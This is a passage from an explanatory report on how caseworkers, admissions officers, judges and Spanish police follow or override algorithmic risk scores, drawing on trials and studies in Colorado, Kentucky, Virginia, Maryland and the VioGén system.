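The recorded meetings were part of a larger randomised trial that began in February 2019 and ran for a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results in 2025 in *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. On any given day, only randomly selected teams could open the scores. Teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, with no matching change for low-risk ones. This fits the transcripts, where both changes were towards more action. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which reviewed a 2023 version of the study, adds that the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5% and that staff relied on it less when they had better information from other sources.

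Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, point out two weaknesses in that trial. Families went through the lottery again each time someone reported them, so those with repeated reports were more likely to have a score at some point, which made the comparison less clear. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, which ended up too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

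Grimon and Mills ran their own trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, also in Colorado. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomly assigned whether teams could see each household's score, and the household kept that status if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. A team listened to the full allegation, one member looked up the score, and the team then deliberated until everyone agreed. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

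Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the scores, and seeing them did not lead teams to investigate high-scoring children more often. Yet when teams could see the scores, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 on average. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower.

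Neither result is strong. The p-value was 0.046 for the index and 0.068 for injuries, so chance could plausibly account for either. Grimon and Mills had also registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or foster-care placements, although the trial was too small to reveal much about placements.

Two further comparisons support the idea that the score helped teams choose which families to investigate. First, the children whom teams did not investigate came to slightly less harm afterwards when teams had access to the score, which suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe. The difference was especially large for children with a score of 20. Their later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked access, but only 0.1 above when teams had it. Teams still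 overrode many scores of 20, but they seem to have chosen better which ones to override. That result is also tentative, with a p-value of 0.07. Second, among the children whom teams did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11% when teams had access to the score and 6% when they did not.

The score did not raise the share of high-scoring children whom teams investigated. If the benefit is real, it may have come from saving staff the work of piecing together a family's past, which let them concentrate on how the new allegation fitted it, as Grimon and Mills suggest. Teams that could see the score mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time a little more often in their notes. The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the researchers could not rule out that seeing any number at all reminded staff to consider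 the family's history.

The flat relationship between scores and decisions in the Douglas County regression doesn't prove that staff ignored the scores. In Larimer County, the share of children investigated barely rose with the score even when teams could not see it, so a Colorado county might show the same pattern with no scores on display. The transcripts are better evidence that Douglas staff ignored the scores. The Larimer teams may have made more use of the score because they saw it before they deliberated, while the Douglas teams saw it afterwards, but the counties differ in other ways and nobody has tested this directly.

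The Douglas County result does not apply to child-welfare staff in general. Two other evaluations found that scores changed decisions, though only slightly in one case. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, staff could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to scores modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families and had no effect for higher-risk ones. The effect faded over time. Scores changed supervisors' decisions more in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised access to scores there for 4,752 child referrals and found that access increased foster-care placements and services for the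 children at highest predicted risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

None of these trials identified which scores were wrong, so their results average over right and wrong scores. If a score works mainly by drawing staff's attention to a family's history, a wrong score might draw attention away from it without changing how often staff follow the scores.

### Two scores for the same applicant

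Ideally, a researcher would test whether a different score would have changed a decision by showing some reviewers a higher score and others a lower one for the same person. In real cases, this would deliberately put some people at a disadvantage. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* by using two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed about individuals.

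The university had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, while applications increased. It introduced a score to help officers decide which applications needed attention. The models used grades, essays, activities and other application data to predict whether the university would admit someone, based on its past decisions. Officers saw the result as a band from 1 to 10, with 10 being the highest predicted chance of admission. No band led to automatic admission or rejection.

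The researchers trained one model on a single year of past applications and the other on two years, then tested both on applicants from a later early-admission round. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant, the first model ranked the admitted one higher 81% of the time and the second did so 82% of the time. But the models put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment in different bands. These differences averaged about two bands. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models that are equally good overall give the same person different scores.

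Suppose one model puts an applicant in band 7 and the other puts her in band 5. Her grades and essays are the same, and the scores differ only because the researchers trained the models on different sets of past applications. The officers saw one model's score, chosen at random for each applicant, and did not know which model it came from.

This is better than comparing applicants who scored 7 with applicants who scored 5. The university did admit more people with higher scores, but those applicants also tended to have stronger files, so officers might have chosen them anyway. With random assignment, the applicants whose higher score appeared and those whose lower score appeared were alike on average in everything else. The effect of the displayed number is therefore a simple subtraction:

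sensitivity = share admitted when officers saw the higher score − share admitted when officers saw the lower score

The calculation includes only the 14,305 applicants with two different scores. It doesn't require judging which score was better or who deserved a place. The ranges in the last column follow from the standard errors that Lee and colleagues report.

| Applicants with two different scores | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in percentage points (95% range) |
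|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score (7,166) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.29 (-0.65 to 1.23) |
| Second model gave the higher score (7,139) | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.56 (-0.34 to 1.46) |
| All (14,305) | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 (-0.23 to 1.07) |

The overall difference had a p-value of 0.21, so the experiment did not detect an effect of the displayed score. It also did not find that the effect grew steadily as the two scores moved further apart, as one would expect if officers relied on the displayed score.

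Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point increase, which the data do not quite exclude, would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The best estimate, 0.42 points, would raise them by about a tenth. Officers clearly did not follow the score mechanically, but it may have had a modest influence.

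The result has at least two explanations. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 5 and a 7 as much the same, which would be sensible given how often the models disagreed. A badly wrong score, such as a 2 that should have been a 9, would not affect officers who ignore scores but might mislead those who disregard only small differences. In about 45% of the disagreements the two scores were one band apart, and few applicants had a gap of five bands or more, so the experiment offers little evidence about errors that large.

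Neither score was known to be wrong. Both models predicted what the university's own officers would do, and there is no correct answer about who should get a place against which to check the predictions. An officer who makes the same decision whether the screen shows a 5 or a 7 has not detected an error. The experiment suggests that an arbitrary change in a score need not change the admissions decision, but it cannot show how often officers accept wrong scores.

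Admissions officers also had less reason than caseworkers to defer to a score. A high admissions score is favourable, and an officer who disregards it rejects one more applicant at a university that rejects about 95% of them. A caseworker who disregards a risk score of 19 may have to explain that decision if the child is later hurt. Douglas County planned to have managers review high-scoring reports that a team wanted to leave uninvestigated, and one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score. The admissions officers' independence may therefore not carry over to staff who handle risk flags.

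As in Allegheny County, reviewers who rely less on scores also get less help from the correct ones. The university wanted scores partly to keep busy officers from overlooking strong applicants, and officers who gave the scores little weight would have lost that help.

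## American judges and risk scores for defendants

American courts use risk scores to help decide who waits for trial in jail and who goes to prison after a conviction. Judges often override the scores, much as the Colorado caseworkers did. Their overrides are unusually hard to check, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released.

### What the scores predict and what judges see

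A pretrial score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit an offence before trial. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to offend again, usually measured by a new arrest or conviction. Most of the tools are simple checklists. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) explains that officials add up points for factors such as age and criminal record, based on how strongly each factor correlated with reoffending in past cases.

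*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the checklist that Kentucky used for pretrial decisions from March 2011. A new charge while an earlier case was pending added 7 points. A missed court date, earlier misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse each added 2 points. A defendant with all four of these risk factors and no others scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. One earlier felony conviction would have raised the score to 14, which counted as high risk.

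Judges in Kentucky heard only the defendant's risk level, not the score. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Judges in Virginia received worksheets before sentencing. The cover page showed the recommended range of sentences and, beneath it, a box that staff ticked for low-risk offenders. Judges had to look through the other pages to find the score. Neither state told judges what probability of reoffending a score represented.

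Risk scores for defendants are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal courts and cites validation studies of six pretrial tools. When one defendant later got into trouble and another did not, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges therefore see many scores that turn out to be poor guides to the defendant.

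### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Suppose judges detain 60 of 100 defendants with high scores and release the other 40, and police later rearrest 10 of those released. This example counts a high score as wrong if the defendant would not have been rearrested after release, although a single outcome can't prove a forecast wrong. The score was therefore wrong for 30 of the people released. The rate at which judges accept wrong scores depends on what the 60 detained defendants would have done if released, which the court can't observe.

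| Detained defendants who would have reoffended, of 60 | Wrong high scores, of 100 | Wrong high scores that judges followed | Wrong-score acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 45 | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| 15 | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 67% |

All four rows fit the same court records. The third row assumes that the detained defendants would have reoffended at the same rate as the released ones, which was a quarter. That assumption may be wrong, because judges have information that the software lacks, such as whether a defendant shows remorse or has a gang tattoo. If they use this information well, the people they detain are more dangerous than the people they release with the same score, and the truth is closer to the top of the table. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

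Assigning cases to judges at random partly solves this problem. Suppose a lenient judge gets 100 defendants and releases 70, of whom 45 stay out of trouble. Stricter judges release only 30 out of 100. Because the assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same number of harmless defendants, so the stricter judges must have detained at least 15 of them. This comparison can't show how many harmless people are among the defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in a 2018 study of bail decisions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg's team had to simulate several assumptions about that last group.

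The missing outcomes also affect what judges learn from experience. McKay points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision. A judge is likely to hear about it if a released defendant commits a crime, but never finds out that a jailed defendant was harmless.

Judges also use sentences to punish and deter, so a judge may imprison someone whom both the judge and the score consider unlikely to reoffend. That decision would not show that the judge had misjudged the risk.

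### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

As in Allegheny County, researchers can identify arithmetic errors without the missing outcomes by redoing the calculation. Maryland's sentencing guidelines recommend a sentence for each case, which court staff calculate on a worksheet and judges do not have to follow. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found cases in which the recommendation did not match the facts, apparently because someone had made a mistake.

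The errors created something close to a natural test of whether judges accept wrong advice when sentencing real defendants. The advice was a recommended sentence rather than a risk score, and no software was involved. For example, two men with similar records might commit similar robberies for which the guidelines call for five years, but a clerk's mistake leads one man's worksheet to recommend three. If the mistake had nothing to do with what the judge wanted, any resulting gap between the two sentences is the effect of the wrong advice. Bushway and colleagues argue that the errors were independent of the judges' preferences.

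The wrong recommendations affected sentences for drug and violent crimes. For violent crimes, judges readily followed recommendations that were too low but gave less weight to those that were too high. Screeners in Allegheny County did the reverse, often investigating families despite scores that were too low but seldom correcting scores that were too high. Judges showed no such asymmetry for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common.

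The asymmetry may have arisen because some judges already thought the guidelines too harsh on violent offenders, so a mistakenly low recommendation gave them the number they wanted. Following advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs is called selective adherence. The screeners in Allegheny, by contrast, may have feared missing a child in danger. If so, reviewers' preferences help determine which errors they accept, and whether those errors are too high or too low can differ between workplaces.

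Errors were rarer for common types of offence and among staff who completed more worksheets, so mistakes tended to occur where staff had less experience. The errors seem to have had little effect on the time people actually served, because parole boards counteracted much of the guidelines' influence. Parole boards see a prisoner later and make their own decision, so they may be a better check than a second person who approves the same worksheet.

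### Virginia judges and young defendants

Virginia introduced its sentencing score for nonviolent offenders statewide in 2002. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and it wanted to free up prison beds by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation, shorter jail terms or other punishments. The score predicted whether someone convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence would get another felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. If the score was below a cutoff, staff ticked a box recommending an alternative punishment.

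Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. Their scores were almost the same, so the main difference was the tick. Offenders with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders had a separate score that could only raise the top of the recommended range. Those who scored just above a cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below, and their sentences were 34% longer.

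The admissions officers who saw arbitrarily different scores for similar applicants barely reacted, whereas these judges did react to a difference of about a point. Some of the effect may have come from judges having less to justify, rather than from the score itself. Virginia judges had to give written reasons for departing from the guidelines, and the tick made a lighter sentence count as compliant.

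Even so, fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion received it. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the share at about 40% for the median judge. That share reflects prosecutors' decisions as well as judges'. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors, who could see the score during negotiations, had a large say in the sentences.

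The clearest pattern in the overrides was leniency toward young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so the score gave them more points, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges may have accepted the score's estimate of a 20-year-old's risk and still thought prison was wrong for someone so young.

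The score did not achieve what the state had hoped. The share of nonviolent offenders going to jail or prison stayed the same overall, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the score, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences.

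Age was a defensible reason to override the score, but race was not. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score widened the statewide racial gap in sentences, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. The gap did grow in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence.

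### Kentucky's recommendations for bail

Kentucky's judges had risk levels before they had recommendations, so researchers can study the effects of each separately. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk without money bail, the payment a defendant must make to leave jail. About 90% of defendants qualified, but judges had been releasing only 32% on those terms. Even a short stay in jail can cause a defendant to lose a job. McKay describes a man in Fayette County who could not pay $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

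Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer on the phone a reason as short as "flight risk". According to Stevenson and Doleac's brief, the median judge overrode it about two thirds of the time. Even so, the law increased releases without money bail by about 50% among defendants with low or moderate risk. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. After accounting for that change, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise in such releases in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

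The recommendation raised the chance of release without money bail by about 15 percentage points even for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge would have recognised these people as low risk without it. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit judges who thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes.

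If Albright is right, a judge may follow a wrong score without believing it because doing so is safer for the judge's career, and better information about the score's errors would not change that. A high score could likewise lead judges to detain defendants by making release riskier for their careers. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who set low bail for someone who later killed, and who faced calls for removal partly because the decision went against the risk assessment. But a score that misrepresents risk can also discredit the officials who use it, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how concerns about legitimacy affect judges' use of pretrial scores.

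The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Lee and colleagues cite an early version of Albright's research for the finding that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In a later version, Albright (2024) estimates that the recommendation raised the chance of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same level of risk had received similar treatment.

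Most of the gap came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges following the recommendation for white defendants and overriding it for Black ones. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few counties more than 30% are. Judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Once Albright allowed for each judge's own response, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The source of the gap makes little difference to a Black defendant in jail, but it matters to a court that wants to close the gap, because training judges to treat defendants alike would have little effect on those who already do so.

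Neither version establishes which overrides were mistakes. Some defendants whom judges kept in jail despite a low score may have been dangerous, and the records cannot show how many.

### A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment

In 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported the first randomised trial of risk scores in a working court. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial checklist of nine factors that more than 40 American counties use. Judges saw the assessment for some cases and decided others without it. They could release a defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash bond. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time.

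Random assignment lets researchers estimate how much the assessment changes the number of unnecessary cash bonds, even though the missing outcomes prevent them from counting those bonds in either group. Suppose that without the assessment, judges release 60 of 100 defendants on a signature, and 48 of them stay out of trouble. With the assessment, judges release 60 of another 100 on a signature, and 52 stay out of trouble. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Judges release four more of these people that way in the second group, so about four fewer have to find cash unnecessarily.

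In the actual trial, judges given the assessment were not significantly better or worse at requiring cash bail from people who would otherwise have reoffended, or at sparing those who would not. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

The 70% therefore doesn't measure how much judges relied on the assessment, because they would have agreed with many of its recommendations anyway. The trial could also have missed a modest effect. With about 950 cases in each group and an error rate near 30%, the margin of error would be around four percentage points either way. Like the child-welfare trials, it averages results over cases with right and wrong scores.

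Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others later studied how the assessment would have done by itself. Their 2025 analysis found that its recommendations would have led to more errors than judges deciding alone, especially more cash bonds for people who did not need them. This supports letting judges override the assessment. It is harder to say that the overrides improved decisions, since judges with the assessment did no better than judges without it.

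### Laboratory experiments with lay people

Experiments in which lay people judge defendants allow closer control. Participants typically read a short description of a past defendant, with or without a risk score, and estimate the chance of reoffending. The experimenters already know what happened, so they can check every answer, but they can use only cases with a recorded outcome.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran one such experiment in 2019. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people who saw a score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the score alone. Participants who saw the score were less likely to expect harmless defendants, Black or white, to reoffend. Among high-risk defendants, however, the score affected judgments of Black and white people differently. In another 2019 experiment, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants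 changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a score.

Green and Chen later found that a score can also change how people decide. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the work, people may change how heavily they weigh risk against other considerations, which can undermine a policy's aims even if their predictions improve. For example, a person who sees a score for the risk of reoffending may think less about how jail would affect the defendant, because that effect has no score. Researchers who measured only the accuracy of predictions would count this as a success.

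These experiments compare people with and without a score. Experiments with planted errors measure the acceptance of wrong scores more directly.

### Are frequent overrides a safeguard?

People who see overrides as a source of error can cite the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, a rule based on the researchers' model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Overriding good scores would reduce that gain.

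Stevenson and Doleac think such estimates may be too high. If judges dislike jailing teenagers, some of what looks like poor prediction is a deliberate choice. Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail partly to avoid this objection, because the law there required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again. But judges may spare young defendants anyway. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an error, so better data on reoffending would not settle it.

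Judges also differ in how well they override algorithms. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss court. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used it well. With so few judges, the contrast is suggestive at best.

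Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on American courts. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They see no evidence that judges rely on scores too much, and think judges' frequent overrides and the scores' fading influence in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias.

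The evidence does not fully support that last conclusion. Override rates, agreement rates and the trial do not show what judges do when a score is wrong. The Maryland study comes closest to showing this. Judges in that study did follow mistaken recommendations, especially when the mistake favoured a violent offender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite it only as evidence that judges are prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

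## VioGén: Spanish police and scores for victims of domestic violence

When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, police in most of Spain use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. The risk level determines how much protection she gets. Officers keep the level VioGén assigns about 95% of the time, whereas American judges often override risk scores. The dangerous error is a score that is too low, because it can leave a woman at serious risk with little more than a phone number and an occasional call.

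Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007. Catalonia and the Basque Country use their own tools.

### From interview to protection

An officer interviews the woman and fills in a form, if possible after checking her account against witnesses, medical reports and police records. The version introduced in 2019 has 35 risk indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, whether the violence has got worse in the past six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. Under the official guide, officers should let the woman speak freely instead of reading out the questions, according to Martínez Garay's *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), an independent assessment from the University of València.

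Each answer has a preset weight, and the weighted total determines the woman's risk level. The ministry keeps the weights secret. Until 2025 there were five levels, each with compulsory measures. The table gives examples from *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book from about 2018 by the system's developers.

| Level | What police had to do |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Give the same help as to anyone who reports a crime, plus advice on protecting herself |
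| Low | Provide a 24-hour contact number and phone her occasionally |
| Medium | Patrol her home and workplace from time to time, and go with her to court if there may be danger |
| High | Patrol frequently, press for an electronic tag on the man and urge her to move somewhere safe |
| Extreme | Guard her around the clock and track the man closely |

The software then summarises the answers and prompts the officer to either accept the level or choose another and give reasons. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, as Martínez, García and colleagues point out in a conference poster.

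If that rule existed from the start, officers did not always follow it. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the software rated a woman's risk as low and officers recorded it as negligible without further enquiries. In 2020 Spain's National Court ruled against the interior ministry for failing to protect her properly. The woman appears to be Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband stabbed her to death near Seville in 2016, about a month after the police assessment.

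Letting officers raise a risk level but not lower it makes sense when the worst error is a score that is too low. But officers who think a level is too high have to keep it, so they will appear in an override log as agreeing with the software.

### The case of Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. The New York Times, which investigated VioGén in 2024, reports that an officer entered the answers into VioGén, the software rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. Her husband left custody the next day. Hemid obtained a restraining order a few days later, but he moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything,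 it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the assessment, her husband stabbed Hemid, who was 32, to death and killed himself.

The police have not released the assessment, so outsiders can't check which answers produced the low rating. The police may have had too little information. Hemid was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours said the police had not interviewed them. The police also had not interviewed administrators at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble.

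In Allegheny County, a screener could discover a wrong score by opening the family's records, which were still correct. A VioGén officer reviews a score that the software calculates from the officer's own answers. If the officer never hears about an earlier attack, looking at the score again won't reveal it, though talking to a neighbour might. Accepting the score in such a case is not automation bias. But the police knew that Hemid's husband beat her regularly and had just used a weapon, and an officer could have considered that reason enough to raise the risk level.

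### What the 95% figure shows

The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita, which is the source cited in both the developers' book and *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an audit by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits the figure to Eticas, which makes it look more recent. The ministry has revised the form several times since 2014, but officials gave The New York Times about the same figure in 2024. If officers could still lower risk levels at the time of the study, some of the other 5% of cases may have been reductions.

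The developers present the figure as a sign that officers agree with the software, while Eticas treats it as evidence that officers defer to the software instead of using their own judgment. An agreement rate can't show which interpretation is correct, because it counts the scores officers accepted whether those scores were right or wrong.

It does suggest that officers correct few of the low scores given to women who later suffer further harm. According to ministry figures that The New York Times published in 2024, about 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% at the low level reported further harm. Suppose 1,000 women have a low score and 140 of them will suffer further harm. If officers raise 5% of these scores, 50 women move to a higher level. Even if all 50 are among the 140, the other 90 keep their low score. Officers could do better only if they can tell those 90 women apart from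 the 860 who will be safe.

The figure may also understate how much officers influence the result. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires a judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. An officer who is worried about a woman could mark the doubtful items as present and get a higher score without overriding the system.

There seems to be no published research on how often officers raise levels or whether they do so for the right women. The ministry could presumably investigate, since officers give reasons when they disagree. But the results would be hard to interpret, because when no attack follows, the extra protection may have prevented it.

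### Women killed after an assessment

By mid-2024, current or former partners had killed 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén since 2007, according to the ministry, which would not disclose the women's scores. The New York Times found scores for 98 women in judicial reviews of homicides published between 2010 and 2022, and 55 of them had a negligible or low score. Sanz Gallardo wrongly combines the two counts and gives the figure as 55 of 247.

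Even if the scores were useful, many deaths would be among women with low scores, because most women have low scores. In 2024, about 83% of the 92,000 active cases were scored negligible or low. If the scores were unrelated to danger, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have had those scores, but only 55 did. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different years. Homicide reviews also leave out women with low scores who stayed safe and women with high scores whom protection may have saved.

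The ministry's main defence is that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. It says partners killed about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system, in some cases more than a year after the first assessment. In 2019 it added a second calculation, the H scale, which uses 13 of the 35 indicators to assess the risk of homicide. If the H scale indicates a high risk, the software automatically raises a negligible or low level to medium or high. Hemid's level stayed low in 2022, so the H scale evidently did not detect the danger.

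Martínez Garay reports that the H scale detected just over 80% of homicides and correctly cleared about 60% of the other women in the old cases used to develop it. Among 100,000 women of whom 30 will be killed, a scale with that accuracy would identify about 25 of the 30, but it would also flag about 40,000 others, too many for officers to give them all close protection.

VioGén is only moderately accurate at predicting repeat violence in general. Martínez Garay cites a study of 7,147 reports in which a woman who later reported new violence had a higher score than a woman who did not about 62% of the time. That is slightly worse than the American pretrial tools, though protection may have lowered the figure by preventing attacks on women with high scores.

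The ministry also says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Martínez Garay finds this consistent with the available data, but it is hard to know what would have happened without VioGén. The best evidence comes from 194 women who were scored as being at some risk but received no police protection. The rate of repeat violence was 38.7% in this group and 13.6% among women with protection. However, the researchers selected cases that police had reopened because of a new complaint, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of protection.

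### Workload, training and responsibility

The police must start patrols if they raise a victim's risk level from low to medium, but keeping it low creates no extra work. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that his province gets about 20 new cases a day and could not protect every victim. A police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites earlier research suggesting that officers question the software less as their workload grows. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it with VioGén data.

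The Eticas foundation claims in a summary of its findings, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, that the system gives only as many extreme scores as the police have the resources to handle. Eticas had no access to the algorithm. The developers write in their book that they set the thresholds at the low end of the scale to keep missed cases rare, and those at the high end to match the frequency of the most serious cases. Even if a staff shortage had no influence on the thresholds, it could still discourage officers from raising scores.

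Eticas also found it unclear who is responsible for the final risk level. An officer who keeps a low score can point to the software if something goes wrong, while one who changes it has to justify the change. The 2020 court ruling doesn't settle whether accepting a low score is legally safe, because in that case officers had recorded a level below the software's.

Police learn in training that they can overrule the software, but specialists are scarce. The two policewomen praised the ministry's courses on gender violence but said there were too few places. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that in 2017 the Civil Guard, which polices rural areas, had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, far fewer than one per station.

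Judges also see the scores, so they could catch an error the police missed. Escarraman's judge refused her a restraining order, citing her score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. In Castellón in 2018, a judge refused to stop a father from seeing his two daughters, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. He killed both girls seven months after the assessment. But Hemid got a restraining order despite her low score, and Martínez Garay found that judges generally give the scores limited weight.

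### What women do not tell the police

Some scores are wrong because the officer never receives relevant information. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, and many women are in shock when they answer it. One woman told The New York Times that she kept getting a low score because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her score rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

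Fear of the authorities may make this worse for women born abroad. Between 2015 and 2021, partners killed 41 foreign-born women and 43 Spanish-born women who had previously reported violence. Martínez Garay calculates that, relative to population, the rate of these killings was about five times as high for foreign-born women, yet they were only about twice as likely to have a score of medium or above. Part of the gap exists because foreign-born women report violence more often. Relative to the number of active cases in Martínez Garay's tables, the rate of killings was a little over twice as high for foreign-born women.

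The ministry replied that foreign-born women are less likely to suffer repeat violence. It gave Martínez Garay's team data on more than 32,000 cases, in which 9% of foreign-born women reported new violence within a year, compared with 18% of Spanish-born women. Country of origin therefore has no weight in the score. But some immigrant women may not go back to the police because they fear deportation or depend on the man for money. If so, many new attacks would be missing from the ministry's data, and both the score and the officer would underestimate the danger.

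### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2. Officials described it as a long-planned update, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The rules are in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the interior ministry's security department (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad), and took effect on 30 June 2025.

The new system has no "negligible" level, so the lowest rating is now "low". Women who would once have been rated negligible should now at least get regular contact with the police. But patrols still start at the medium level, so the change does little for a woman who is rated low when she should be rated high.

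The changes to how police gather information may matter more. Officers must try to check the woman's account against other sources and mark as few answers as possible "unknown". They can redo the assessment during the first 72 hours. They must also tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had known their level. A woman who is told that her risk is low may realise that she left something out.

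Under the order, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not it agrees with the software, but can still only raise the score. There appears to be no published evaluation yet of whether officers now raise more scores or fewer women suffer repeat violence. Sanz Gallardo's 2026 commentary still relies on the old 95% figure.

### Why RisCanvi needs a different rule

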